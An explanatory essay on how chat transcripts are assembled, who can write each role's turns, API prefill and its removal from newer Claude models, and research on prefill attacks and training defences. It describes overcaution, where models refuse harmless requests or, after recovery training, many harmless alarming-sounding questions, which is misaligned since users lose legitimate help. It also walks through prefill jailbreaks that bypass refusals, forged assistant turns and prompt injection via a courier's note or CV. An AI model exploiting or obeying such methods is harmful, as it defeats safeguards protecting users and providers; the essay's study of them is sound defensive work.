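# Which parts of a conversation transcript developers should be allowed to write

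## How a transcript is built and who writes each part

A chat application that runs on a large language model usually involves three parties. The provider, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, runs the model and sells access to it through an API, an interface that other programs call over the internet. The developer writes the application that calls the API, and the end user types into it. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, which introduces the company's guiding document for its model Claude, names the same three parties and calls the developers "operators". For each reply, the application sends the provider a transcript, the full list of messages so far, and the model writes the next message from it. Each message, or turn, has a role label, such as system, user, assistant or tool, that marks whose turn it is.

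In principle, the model writes the assistant turns. Many APIs also let developers write them, and developers often have ordinary reasons to do so. For example, they might write a couple of sample answers to show the model the right tone, or trim a long conversation to fit the context window. The same access lets someone insert statements the model never made, in the hope that it will go along with them.

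An online kitchenware shop has a support assistant. The developer has written a system message telling the assistant to answer questions about orders and keep to the thirty-day returns policy. The developer also wrote both sides of the example exchange that follows, in which a customer asks how long delivery takes and the assistant answers in two short sentences. Then a real customer writes in about a kettle that arrived cracked. The model replies that it will check the order and calls the shop's order-lookup tool, a program that the application runs on the model's behalf. The tool returns the order record, which includes a note that the courier typed at the door. Last, the developer starts the model's next reply with the words "About your order:" and the model continues from there. Developers call this prefill. Some newer models don't accept it, including a Claude model that cormierjohn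 used on the cloud platform Databricks (*FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*).

### Why the developer can change any of it

Most chat APIs keep no memory from one request to the next. Anthropic's developer guide *Using the Messages API* calls this "stateless", meaning that the developer always sends the full history. OpenAI's *Conversation state* likewise describes each text request as "independent and stateless". In Google's *Manage application history*, the application stores a list of roles and texts and selects what to send with each call.

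When the shop's customer asks a second question, the application sends everything again: the system message, the made-up exchange about delivery, the complaint about the kettle, the model's answer to it, and the order record. Between the two requests, the model's answer sits in the shop's database as plain text, so the developer can correct a typo in it, shorten it to save money, or replace it. The developer can also include an answer the model never gave. Anthropic tells developers that earlier turns need not come from Claude, and calls the made-up ones "synthetic".

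Both companies also offer to store the conversation on their own servers. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default, so a developer can continue from a stored one by giving its identifier. It also has a separate conversation object that lasts longer. This saves the developer from keeping track of the transcript, but OpenAI still bills for all the earlier input in the chain. Anthropic has a similar feature in beta called message threads, which expire five minutes after the last request. Developers can still send the whole transcript themselves, which is the obvious choice if they want to edit earlier turns.

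Reasoning is the main part of a transcript that developers cannot freely edit. Many models work through a problem in text before they answer, and OpenAI returns that reasoning to developers in encrypted form. Developers can store it and send it back, but they cannot read it or write their own. OpenAI also instructs them to preserve the history that produced it.

### From messages to tokens

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts what comes next. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that hosts many open-weight models, treats this as the key to understanding chat models: training on conversations changes what they write, but they still only continue a sequence. A conversation starts as a list of messages, so a rule called the chat template has to flatten it into one string. It inserts special tokens, which are reserved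 markers that show where each turn begins and ends and which role it has.

In the shop's case, the template writes a marker for the system role, then the developer's instructions, then a marker that closes the turn. It does the same for the imaginary customer and assistant, the real customer, the model's real reply and the order record. Finally, it opens another assistant turn, adds "About your order:", and leaves the turn open. The model then predicts the tokens that follow, one at a time.

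Whether the model writes as the assistant depends on which marker came last. Hugging Face explains that when a developer has begun the reply, the software leaves off the closing marker so that the model continues the developer's sentence instead of starting a new one. It also explains that if the marker that opens an assistant turn is missing, the model may continue the user's message, adding to the customer's complaint instead of answering it.

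The markers are conventions. Hugging Face compares two chat models trained from the same base model, Mistral-7B. One model's format puts tags around the user's messages and leaves the assistant's text untagged, while the other's puts a speaker token before every turn. Each format works for the model trained on it, but a model given the wrong markers performs drastically worse. A marker affects the model's output because a certain kind of text repeatedly followed it in training.

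Earlier APIs showed developers how a transcript was structured. Developers used to send Anthropic one raw string in which every turn began with "Human:" or "Assistant:", and the system prompt was whatever came before the first "Human:". The programmer Simon Willison disliked this design. But in *Claude*, a short note on its documentation, Willison (2023) credited Anthropic with honesty, because OpenAI's tidier-looking messages also ended up in "a single token stream".

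*openai's chat markup language*, a copy by the GitHub user edwardzjl (2023), preserves OpenAI's early description of its format. OpenAI wrote that the format makes the source of each piece of text explicit to the model, and hoped this might in time solve injection, in which someone slips in text that the model mistakes for somebody else's instruction. OpenAI also warned that if an application pastes user input straight into a raw string, a user can open a false turn by typing out a marker.

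Reserved tokens largely solve that problem, provided the software never converts typed text into them. A marker is then evidence that the software assembling the transcript put it there, but not evidence of who wrote the words after it. The made-up answer about delivery and the model's real answer about the kettle follow the same assistant marker, and the markers would be identical if the developer had invented both. Any clue would have to be in the wording. Proving who wrote the text would require a check outside the token stream, such as a cryptographic signature that the provider attaches to its model's text and verifies when the text comes back.

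David C, technical director for platforms research at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, makes a similar point about instructions in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He argues that databases can be built to keep commands apart from data, while for a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". A model can be trained to favour instructions over data, but the underlying technology doesn't separate the two. Authorship is a somewhat different matter, but models also learn the distinction between roles through training. A well-trained distinction can be strong, but it can still fail on input unlike anything in training.

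### Author, label and authority

Much confusion about transcripts comes from failing to distinguish between a turn's author, label and authority. The author is whoever composed the words, the label is the role that the application attached, and the authority is how much weight the model should give to the turn's instructions when instructions conflict.

The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, defines a role as specifying "the source of each message" (OpenAI, 2025). It defines assistant messages as text that came from the language model, but later notes that developers may send assistant messages that the assistant never generated. Taken literally, the two statements conflict. Most likely, the definition gives the normal case and the later remark describes what the API accepts. OpenAI also states that the application always sets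 the role and the model never does, so whoever built the request chose the label.

Other labels are just as loose. OpenAI says the user role covers input from end users but is also a "catch-all" for data that someone wants to give the model. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains that Claude's API has no separate role for tools and that their results go inside user messages. The courier's note would therefore reach Claude in a user turn, the same kind of turn as the customer's complaint. The meaning of "system" also varies between companies. In the Model Spec, system messages come from OpenAI itself, and the shop's instructions would go under a separate developer role. On Anthropic's API, the developer writes the system message and, with recent models, can add more of them partway through a conversation.

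The shop's transcript, taken part by part, looks like this:

| Part of the transcript | Label | Author in this case | Who else could have written it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions on orders and returns | system | the developer | anyone whose text the developer pastes in, such as a supplier |
| Example question about delivery | user | the developer | a past customer, if the developer copied a real question |
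| Example answer | assistant | the developer | the model, if the developer saved a good answer from another day |
| Complaint about the kettle | user | the customer | the developer, when testing or inventing a conversation |
| Reply that it will check the order | assistant | the model | the developer, by editing the stored copy; the customer, if that copy sits in the customer's browser |
| Order record with courier's note | tool, or part of a user turn | the shop's software and the courier | the developer, who can send any result at all |
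| "About your order:" | assistant | the developer | the model, if an earlier reply broke off there |

A message's authority depends on its label, because the label is what the model has to go on. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks roles and gives assistant and tool messages no authority of their own; other providers have their own rankings. (OpenAI revised the Model Spec in August 2026, and the changes it announced in its *Model Release Notes* do not mention roles.) If the courier's note contained an order to refund the customer twice, a model that followed the ranking would ignore the order.

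Invented assistant turns can strongly influence the model even though they rank at the bottom and have no authority. Authority determines which instruction wins when two conflict, but the example answer about delivery contains no instruction. The developer included it because the model will tend to answer the next customer in the same manner. Similarly, a made-up turn in which the assistant has already promised a refund would presumably make the model more likely to keep that promise. OpenAI seems aware that a low rank doesn't prevent this influence, because it adds that the assistant should not let lower-ranking content, "including its own previous messages", affect how it interprets higher-level principles.

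### Who might misuse authorship

Developers have the most access, since they can write every part of the transcript listed in the table. Anyone with an API account is a developer, whether or not they represent a company with a product, and OpenAI acknowledges that some developers are their own end users. OpenAI also says that in API applications the assistant has no way of knowing whether a separate end user exists. A person who wants to get past a model's refusals can therefore skip the shop's chat window, open an account, and write both sides of the conversation.

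The shop's customer normally controls only the text of the user turns. The customer can paste a fake dialogue there, or claim that the assistant agreed to something yesterday, but the transcript still correctly labels that text as the user's. If the shop's developers carelessly keep the transcript in the browser and have the server pass on whatever the browser sends back, the customer can also rewrite the assistant's turns.

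The courier has no access to the system but writes one line that ends up inside it. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV for the recruiter's model to approve the application. The applicant doesn't need to forge a turn, because the recruiter's software normally passes the CV's text to the model.

Suppose a provider forbids developers to write assistant turns, and enforces the ban by checking each one against what its model produced. The person with the API account can no longer put invented words under the assistant label, but can still quote them in a user turn. The check also stops the customer who tampered with the browser copy, but not the customer who pastes a fake dialogue into the chat window, or the courier. Against people like the courier, David C favours limits on what the application can do, and passes on a rule of thumb that while a model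 processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. In the shop, this would mean that an assistant which has just read a courier's note cannot issue refunds on its own. The shop's application could follow this rule because it has the source of each piece of text, whereas the provider has only the labels the application sent and any record it keeps of its own model's output.

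A provider's rule applies only on its own servers. Whoever runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, also runs the template. OpenAI distributes its gpt-oss models with a library for this step, which turns a list of labelled messages into tokens. The person running it can put any text after any marker.

A provider can decide what its own API will accept, and it can set different rules for different parts of the transcript, such as the system message and the opening words of a reply. Should developers be allowed to write each part freely, only under certain conditions, or not at all?

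## Writing the first words of the model's reply

The kitchenware shop's "About your order:" is a prefill, text that a developer writes to start the model's next reply. The only differences from other assistant messages are that a prefill comes last and the provider's software leaves its turn open.

A developer can set the format of a reply by writing only its first character. In an example from Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response*, a guide from the time of Claude 2.1, the user message describes a small smart-home device and asks for its name, size, price and color as an object in JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data. The developer then adds an assistant message containing only an opening brace, `{`. Claude's reply starts with `"name": "SmartHome Mini"`, continues through the size, price and colors, and ends with the closing brace. The API returns only the text Claude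 added, so the developer's program puts the opening brace back before reading the object.

Without the brace, Claude might well have opened with a friendly sentence about the information it had found, and a program expecting JSON would have failed on the first word. The brace prevents this because the reply has already started, and in the text that models learn from, an opening brace in this sort of context is nearly always followed by a field name.

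Only the brace is guaranteed, though. The model predicts the rest as usual, and the result may not match the request. In Anthropic's own example, the request was for "color", but the reply has a field called "colors" that holds a list, so a program that looked up "color" would find nothing.

### What developers used it for

Fixed formats were the most common reason to use prefill, or at least the one given most often in Anthropic's guides. Prefill can skip introductions in nearly the same way. A developer who wants only a summary writes the introductory line into the prefill, and the model continues with the summary itself.

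Developers could also use prefill to steer the content of a reply. In an example from Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a later version of the guide, the user asks for Claude's favourite colour. In the developer's prefill, Claude first denies having one, then picks green, and the text stops at "because", so Claude only has to supply the reason. For role-play, the same guide suggests starting replies with the character's name in square brackets to remind Claude to stay in character, even in long conversations.

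Developers also used prefill to solve practical problems in running an application. If a reply hits its token limit halfway through a sentence, the developer can send the fragment back as a prefill and the model continues from where it stopped. Moonshot AI's *Use Partial Mode Feature of Kimi API*, a guide to the Chinese company's Kimi models, recommends this method. In very long conversations, developers used prefill to repeat important context just before the model began to write.

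Developers also used prefill when Claude refused harmless requests. They wrote the opening of a cooperative answer, and Claude tended to continue it. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists steering around "unnecessary refusals" among the old uses of prefill. The same technique can also get a model past a justified refusal.

*Prefix Use Cases*, from the French company Mistral, describes some uses that Anthropic's guides don't cover. It sets up an assistant that must talk like a pirate and always in French, and notes that some models slip out of the required language even when the system message firmly requires it. Starting the reply with a line in French fixes this. Mistral then removes the system message and gets much the same behaviour from a three-word prefill, "Assistant Pirate Français". It warns, however, that a prefill alone can produce noisy answers, and recommends using both.

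Mistral also uses prefill as a safeguard. After the user's message, the developer begins the model's reply with a promise to answer with care and respect, so the user's text sits between two pieces of text the developer wrote. Mistral says this makes it much harder for users to get the model to break its rules. Its evidence is one demonstration on an old model, with no success rates, which shows that the method can work but gives little indication of how often it does.

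### How Anthropic ended it

In January 2025 Anthropic was still extending prefill, letting developers combine it with tools. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record the launch of Claude Opus 4.6 without prefill on 5 February 2026. Sonnet 4.6, also without prefill, followed twelve days later. If a request to either model ends with a prefilled assistant message, the API returns a 400 (bad request) error instead of a reply. The small, cheap Haiku line kept prefill until Haiku 5.5 came out in October 2026. Models older than the 4.6 generation, including Haiku 4.5, still accept it.

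The ban covers only the start of the model's reply. Anthropic says developers can still add assistant messages elsewhere in the conversation, so the shop can keep its made-up exchange about delivery times and only has to remove the prewritten opening "About your order:".

Anthropic's stated reason for removing prefill is that its models are now intelligent enough, and follow instructions well enough, that developers no longer need it for most uses. That explains why developers could manage without prefill, but not why Anthropic removed it, since a feature that few people need can usually stay. Neither the prompting guide nor the release note for Opus 4.6 gives a safety reason. Removing prefill closes off a way around refusals, and someone at Anthropic probably thought of that, but a safety motive remains an inference.

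### What broke in other people's software

In *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, a developer who posts as ProAndMax complained that there had been no deprecation period. Code that stayed on an older model did keep working. But requests with prefills failed when developers switched to the better model, and anyone with prefills scattered through a large program had a lot of rewriting to do. ProAndMax released a wrapper that catches the trailing assistant message and turns it into an instruction to start the reply with those words.

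Much of the breakage affected software whose makers don't seem to have wanted prefill. If an application accidentally left an assistant message at the end of the list, older models would continue the text, but Claude 4.6 returned an error. In *Discourse AI*, a thread on the support forum of the discussion software Discourse, a user reported that an AI bot that had worked well with Claude 4.5 now returned the prefill error. In *Tool calls fail on Claude 4.6 models*, jcbjoe reported the same error from Pipecat, a framework for building AI agents, whenever the model called a tool. The team behind LiveKit, a similar framework, had worked around the error by appending a blank message.

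In *Bug*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users of Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool, describe Claude sessions that ran for several minutes and then failed. One user lost 130 paid credits and another lost 500, with no usable output. The first poster suspected that Antigravity was leaving an incomplete assistant message at the end of the history. That fits the error text, but nobody from Google confirmed it in the thread. Complaints continued for months. In *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, an Antigravity user who was still getting the error in June 2026 roughly estimated that over 70% of requests failed.

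The usual fix was to add a user message at the end. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) announces that this agent framework now does so automatically, after what it calls silent failures or malformed requests. The fix suits applications that never meant to prefill. If the developer did mean to, the model now answers the added message instead of continuing the reply the developer started, and the application no longer gets an error that would reveal the problem.

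On Databricks, cormierjohn instead deleted the trailing assistant message before forwarding each request, but acknowledged that this silently degraded any application that relied on prefill. A Databricks employee suggested sending those requests directly to Anthropic, which would not have helped because the model was Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic's own API also refuses prefill for that model.

### How well the replacements work

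For JSON, structured outputs work better than the prefill they replace. The developer supplies a schema, a formal description of the fields and the kind of value each may hold. The provider compiles it into a grammar and, as the model writes, blocks tokens that would break that grammar. If the schema had required "color", the reply about the smart-home device could not have contained "colors" instead. For classification, the schema can list the permitted labels. Anthropic introduced the feature as a beta in November 2025 and made it generally available on its own API on 29 January 2026, a week before releasing Opus 4.6, which does not support prefill.

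A schema helps less if the developer wants something other than JSON, such as YAML or the rest of a half-written line of code. The developer then has to ask the model for it in the instructions. Anthropic suggests trying plain instructions first even for JSON, and says newer models reliably match complex schemas when told to, especially if the application retries after a failure. The mention of retries is a fair sign that instructions don't guarantee the right output.

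*Better Models Worse Tools*, a developer's blog post, describes a small test in which Claude Opus 4.8 failed around 20% of the time when continuing one user's session. Switching on strict tool use, which enforces a schema on the model's tool calls, eliminated the failures. The developer could reproduce the fault only with that particular session, so the 20% figure doesn't indicate the typical rate. The result suggests that enforcement can still matter on a recent and capable model.

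Anthropic recommends getting rid of introductions by telling the model in the system message to respond directly, and deleting any preamble that remains. This is good enough for a program that processes finished replies, but more awkward in a shop's live chat, where the customer sees the words as they arrive and may read the preamble before the application can remove it. The shop could display "About your order:" itself and ask the model to write only what comes next. Most replies would probably fit, but because the model would be starting a new turn, it would sometimes greet the customer after the colon.

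Losing prefill hurts developers most when they need to resume an interrupted answer. With prefill, the model continued from the last token, even in the middle of a word or an indented block of code. Now the developer has to write a user message that says the previous response was interrupted, quotes its ending, and asks Claude to continue from there. Even if the model complies, it may repeat half a sentence or open with an acknowledgement, so the application has to find where the two parts join. If a delay would do no harm, Anthropic suggests retrying the request, which means paying for the whole answer twice. The problem comes up less often than it used to because the newest Claude models can write up to 128,000 tokens in one reply, but connections still drop.

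Reminders still work fairly well after the change. Anthropic advises developers to move them into the user turn, or to supply the context through tools or during compaction, when the application replaces older turns with a summary. A reminder in the user turn has the same label as the customer's own words, so the model could treat it as something the customer wrote. Since Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, developers can avoid this by adding a system message after the customer's turn. Mistral's safeguard would also work there, with the promise of care and respect rewritten as an instruction.

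Developers who begin replies with a character's name in brackets can also use a reminder instead. This may be less reliable, because the bracketed name made the reply begin in character, whereas a reminder is only an instruction to do so. The difference should rarely matter for a model that follows instructions well, but developers of long role-play applications have reason to test it.

Anthropic offers no substitute mechanism for getting past unnecessary refusals. It says that Claude is now much better at refusing only when it should, and that a clear request should be enough. The guide gives no figures for this. A developer whose harmless request is still refused can reword it or use another model, but can no longer overrule Claude by writing the first sentence of its reply. This is the only use on Anthropic's list where the developer loses control entirely, and it is also where a provider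 has the most reason to take that control away.

### Why forced tool calls went too

Normally the model decides whether to call a tool, such as the shop's order lookup, but developers could force a call through a setting in the request. Some did this only to get data in a fixed format. They defined a tool whose inputs were the fields they wanted, forced the model to call it, and read the inputs the model had filled in.

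Forcing a tool call was another form of prefill. Anthropic's *Define tools* explained in July 2026 that the API prefilled the assistant message so that the reply began as a tool call, which prevented the model from writing an explanation first. The guide's sample request used Claude Opus 4.8, so Anthropic's servers were still writing the start of replies on a newer model months after the company had stopped developers from doing so. The models could still continue a reply that someone else had begun, but Anthropic had changed who was allowed to begin it.

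A forced call leaves no place for reasoning, because thinking comes before the answer and the API has already written the start of a tool call. Anthropic therefore rejected forced calls whenever a developer had thinking switched on. The Chinese company DeepSeek has the same rule and instructs developers to disable thinking before they force a call, according to its *Chat Completions API*.

Developers cannot turn off thinking on several of Anthropic's newest models. According to LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests on to many providers, Claude Fable 5.1 does not accept forced tool calls because thinking is always on and a forced call would skip it. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists the permanent thinking and the error for forced tool use side by side.

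The explanation doesn't fit every model. Claude Fable 5 also thinks all the time, yet it accepted forced calls. Sonnet 5.5 rejects them even though developers can turn off the thinking at the start of its replies. So although the conflict is real, Anthropic had some choice about how to resolve it.

The same conflict may have contributed to the end of prefill, since the first words of an answer come before the model's reasoning if a developer writes them. It can't have been the only reason, because thinking was optional on Opus 4.6 and Anthropic could have kept prefill for requests without it. DeepSeek makes prefill compatible with reasoning in another way, through a beta feature that lets developers write the start of both the reasoning and the answer.

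Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* recommends that, instead of forcing a tool call, developers leave the choice to the model, name the tool in the instructions, and turn on strict tool use. If the application needs the call regardless of the user's request, the developer can add a system message saying that the call is required and that the reply must open with it. Strict tool use guarantees that any call has the right form, but not that the model will make one. Developers who only wanted well-formed data should use structured outputs, which do constrain the reply. If every complaint to the shop must trigger an order lookup, the application can run the lookup itself and give the model the result.

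The loss of prefill most affects organisations that manage their own encryption keys. Anthropic doesn't offer them structured outputs or strict tool use on its Fable models, all of which reject prefill. From Fable 5.1 onwards, the models also reject forced tool calls, so these organisations can only ask for the format they want and check the result in their own code.

### Who still offers prefill

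Several of Anthropic's competitors still let developers write the first words of the model's reply, usually calling the feature prefix completion or partial mode. The developer puts an assistant message at the end of the list and, in most cases, adds a flag marking it as unfinished. Mistral documents such a flag, as does Moonshot AI for Kimi K3. Alibaba Cloud's *Partial mode* gives the example of a half-written Fibonacci function that the model completes, and lists Qwen4-Max, the flagship that Alibaba launched in November 2026, among the supported models. Qwen's *Partial mode*, an earlier guide to the same feature, lists at least one model that supports it only with reasoning turned off. Huawei Cloud (2026) offers prefix completion on models that it hosts, and suggests it for code, stories and email replies.

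| Provider | Name of the feature | Conditions | Date of the documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | prefill | only on models older than Claude 4.6 | November 2026 or later |
| DeepSeek | prefix completion, in beta | needs a separate beta address; also accepts the start of the reasoning | November 2026 |
| Mistral | prefix | the reply repeats the supplied text | December 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | partial mode | developers should not combine it with JSON mode; the reply omits the supplied text | August 2026 |
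| Alibaba Cloud | partial mode | selected Qwen models, some only without reasoning | November 2026 or later |
| Huawei Cloud | prefix completion | hosted models, including DeepSeek's | August 2026 |

Whether OpenAI and Google support a prefix is less clear. LiteLLM's *Pre-fix Assistant Messages* lists DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic as the providers that do, but not OpenAI or Google. Absence from the list is weak evidence, though, because the list also omits Moonshot and Alibaba, which do offer a prefix, and includes Anthropic without any exception for newer models.

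OpenAI accepts assistant messages written by developers, but that doesn't show whether the model will continue them. A server can accept such a message at the end of the list, close the turn, and have the model start a new reply after it. *Partial Mode Support*, by bibibi12345, reports that Moonshot's own API for Kimi K3 continues the last assistant message, while the script Moonshot released with the model's weights treats that message as finished.

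People who run the weights themselves can edit that script or use server software with the option built in. For example, vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, has a request field called `continue_final_message` that keeps the last turn open.

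## How prefill weakens refusals, and how far training helps

Safety training teaches a chat model to refuse harmful requests, and a refusal nearly always begins in the first few words of the reply. Prefill lets the developer write those words. If the developer writes an agreement to help, the model continues from there and often provides what it would otherwise have withheld.

Let x be the request and y₁, y₂, … the tokens of the reply. Normally the model samples the first token from P(y₁ | x), the second from P(y₂ | x, y₁), and each later token from a distribution that depends on the request and all the tokens so far. With prefill, the developer fixes the first k tokens, ŷ₁ to ŷₖ, and the model samples its first token from P(yₖ₊₁ | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ). *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) defines prefill this way.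 The model itself is unchanged, but it never samples the tokens in which it would have refused.

Suppose a model responds to a certain harmful request by opening with a refusal 98% of the time and with some form of agreement the other 2% (the numbers here are invented). It never gives the harmful answer after opening with a refusal, but after an agreement it does so 90% of the time and otherwise changes course and refuses. The chance of a harmful answer is then 0.02 × 0.9, or 1.8%. If a developer prefills the agreement, every response begins with it, so the chance of a harmful answer rises to 90% and the chance of a refusal falls from about 98% to 10%.

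Training could make this model safer by making agreement rarer at the start, or by making the model more likely to change course after it has agreed. On ordinary requests the two are hard to tell apart:

| Invented model | Chance of an agreeing opening | Chance of harm after it | Harm on an ordinary request | Harm with prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2% | 90% | 1.8% | 90% |
| Trained to agree less often | 0.1% | 90% | 0.09% | 90% |
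| Trained to change course | 2% | 5% | 0.1% | 5% |

A company that tested only ordinary requests would see almost no difference between the two trained models.

### Safety in the first few tokens

Real chat models in 2024 closely resembled the one trained to agree less often. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) argues that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply and leaves the rest close to what a model without that training would write, a pattern it calls shallow safety alignment.

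To measure it, they took 330 harmful instructions and had a jailbroken model write a harmful answer to each. At each token of every answer, they compared the next-token predictions of a safety-trained model with those of its base model. They used the KL divergence, the sum over all possible tokens v of P_trained(v) × log(P_trained(v) / P_base(v)), which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their predictions differ more. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the trained model predicted its continuation much as the base model did.

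They also tried the reverse, using prefill to make unsafe models safer. The Llama-2 base model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers started its replies with a short apology and refusal, the rate fell to 2.1%, and for Gemma's base model it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. In ordinary text, people who have just declined to do something rarely go on to do it, so a base model will usually continue a refusal even without safety training. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its measured effect by making replies likely to open with a refusal.

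The usual training methods give a model little reason to learn to refuse once a reply has begun to comply. Human experts who write sample answers don't naturally write one that starts to help with a crime and then refuses mid-sentence. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on replies the model generates itself. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training almost never penalises it for continuing one.

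If this account is right, prefilling the opening of a harmful answer should undo much of the safety training. Without a prefill, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful answers. When Qi and colleagues prefilled the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests the model fulfills) was 42.1%, and with forty tokens it was 57.0%. Most of the increase came from the first five tokens, as the account predicts. But the model still resisted in over 40% of cases after forty tokens, so its safety training had some effect beyond the opening tokens.

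Experiments with fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples, are further evidence that refusals depend on the first few tokens of a response. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised the success rate of attacks from 1.5% to 88.9%. When the researchers repeated this with a strong penalty for changing the model's predictions for the first five tokens, and only a weak penalty after that, the rate rose to just 4.6%.

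Later models are generally still vulnerable. Struppek and colleagues measured attack success rates from 74% to over 90% on most of the large, recent open-weight models they compared, and close to 100% on nearly all of them when an attacker could choose among many openings. *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (Brůna, Bridges and Ek, 2026) reports rates as high as 99% in tests that covered supplied reasoning as well as supplied answers.

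Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the three models in that last study, hardly reacted to prefill. When the researchers supplied only an opening, it complied with 1% of 100 harmful requests, compared with between 19% and 83% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Brůna and colleagues note that Anthropic lists susceptibility to prefill among its evaluations of Haiku 4.5. Because the researchers used the official API and a well-known public set of requests, their result doesn't establish how much of the resistance comes from training, or how the model would respond to less familiar requests. It does show that a provider can accept prefill and still keep most of its model's refusals.

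### Training on what follows a bad opening

The most direct remedy is to train the model on examples that ordinary training lacks, in which a refusal follows the start of a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues built 256 examples, each consisting of a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. The model sees the request and the first k tokens of the harmful answer, and learns to continue with the refusal by minimising −log P(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ). Half the time k is zero, which is ordinary refusal training. Otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The resulting text is incoherent because it breaks off an answer and apologises without any transition, but the model needs to learn to do this. To keep the model useful, they also trained it on harmless instructions paired with the answers it gave before this training.

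Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, trained at the same positions but took the target from the model's own behaviour. Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way whether or not someone has added misleading context. The researchers recorded which token the model predicted first for a harmful request without any prefill, usually the start of a refusal. They then added the prefill and, at every position along it, penalised the model for predicting any other token. Wherever the developer's text stops, the model should be inclined to start its refusal.

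They also tried to make the model's internal activations match instead of its output. This failed because the model processes text from left to right, so its activations over the user's request are the same with or without a prefill, and there is no difference to correct. One such method raised the effect of prefill on Gemma-3-27B from 36% to 80%. A defence has to change what the model does after the prefill begins, because the prefill has no influence before then.

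*INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more varied form of recovery training. Its main aim is to protect open-weight models from abliteration, an edit to a model's weights that removes its tendency to refuse. But one term in the training objective teaches the model to refuse after an opening that agrees to the request, and the procedure picks a new opening for every request at every step. This makes it harder for the model to succeed by learning to refuse only after a few stock phrases.

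Backtracking lets the model repair part of a reply, while an earlier method, resetting, discards the whole reply. Backtracking therefore preserves more useful text when one offensive sentence turns up in several pages of good work. In *BSAFE*, Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) train the model to emit a special token when its reply has gone wrong, copy out the offending passage, emit a second special token and write a safe replacement. They generated 128,000 questions and answers for training, many of which start well and turn harmful partway through.

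The remaining two methods weren't designed mainly for prefill. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, start from the finding that many models depend heavily on a single direction in their internal activations to refuse. If that direction is suppressed, the model complies. Their procedure finds the direction, blocks it, and trains the model to refuse without it. It then finds the new direction the model now relies on, blocks both, and trains again, for a total of ten rounds. The name comes from engineering, where a fail-closed system denies access when one of its parts breaks.

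In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) train a model to plan its answer before deciding whether to give it. In a section the user doesn't see, the model summarises what it would say, checks the summary against safety policies, and then answers or refuses. The idea is that a harmful request is easier to disguise than the answer to it. The paper reports that the trained model does better than the base model under prefill and other attacks.

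Five of the defences have figures for prefill:

| Defence | Models tested | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery training | Llama-2-7B-Chat | success rate, openings of 5 to 40 tokens | 42.1–57.0% | 2.8–4.5% |
| Backtracking | four models, 1 to 9 billion parameters | success rate | 61.0–77.0% | 5.0–6.3% |
| Output-level consistency training | Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-27B | rise in compliance caused by prefill | 52% and 36% | 0% for both |
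| Fail-closed alignment | five models, 2 to 14 billion parameters | average success rate, openings of 5 to 25 tokens | 49.6% | 21.7% |
| INSEP, including varied openings | eight models, 1 to 14 billion parameters | average harm score from 0 to 1 | 0.339 | 0.036 |

The rows aren't a ranking, because the models, requests, openings and judges differ. The harm score gives partial credit to partly harmful replies, so it isn't a success rate. Still, the four defences that train on bad openings reduced the measured effect of prefill to low levels, while fail-closed alignment, which doesn't train on them, was much less reliable.

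Its average combines very different results across models. After training, prefill succeeded at most 5.5% of the time on three of the five models, but between 83.5% and 87.5% of the time on Llama3-8B, which accounts for more than three quarters of the remaining average. Yet six attacks that work through the user's message succeeded against the same trained Llama3-8B only 0.5% of the time on average, the lowest rate of the five models. A model can therefore be very hard to trick through its prompt and still be vulnerable when someone else starts its reply. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may need training aimed specifically at prefill.

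Other results also suggest that training specifically against prefill reduces its effect more than other safety training does. Gautam and colleagues found that consistency training against ordinary jailbreaks reduced the effect of prefill on Gemma-3-27B only from 52% to 34%. (The 52% differs from the untrained figure in the table because it comes from a different test in the same paper.) When Brugere and colleagues retrained their defence on Qwen2.5-7B without the term for varied openings, it lowered the prefill harm score from 0.101 to 0.062. The full defence lowered it to 0.022.

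### What the defences leave exposed

Recovery training can make a model refuse harmless questions. Qi and colleagues found little loss of usefulness on ordinary instructions, where the trained model's answers beat a reference model's 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. But when Coalson and Hong applied the method to newer models, they also tested fifty harmless questions that sound alarming. The share that Llama3-8B answered fell from 98% to 26%, and Gemma2-2B's share fell from 98% to 40%. This is a serious loss for people with legitimate questions about medicines or security, and a general test of usefulness could easily miss it.

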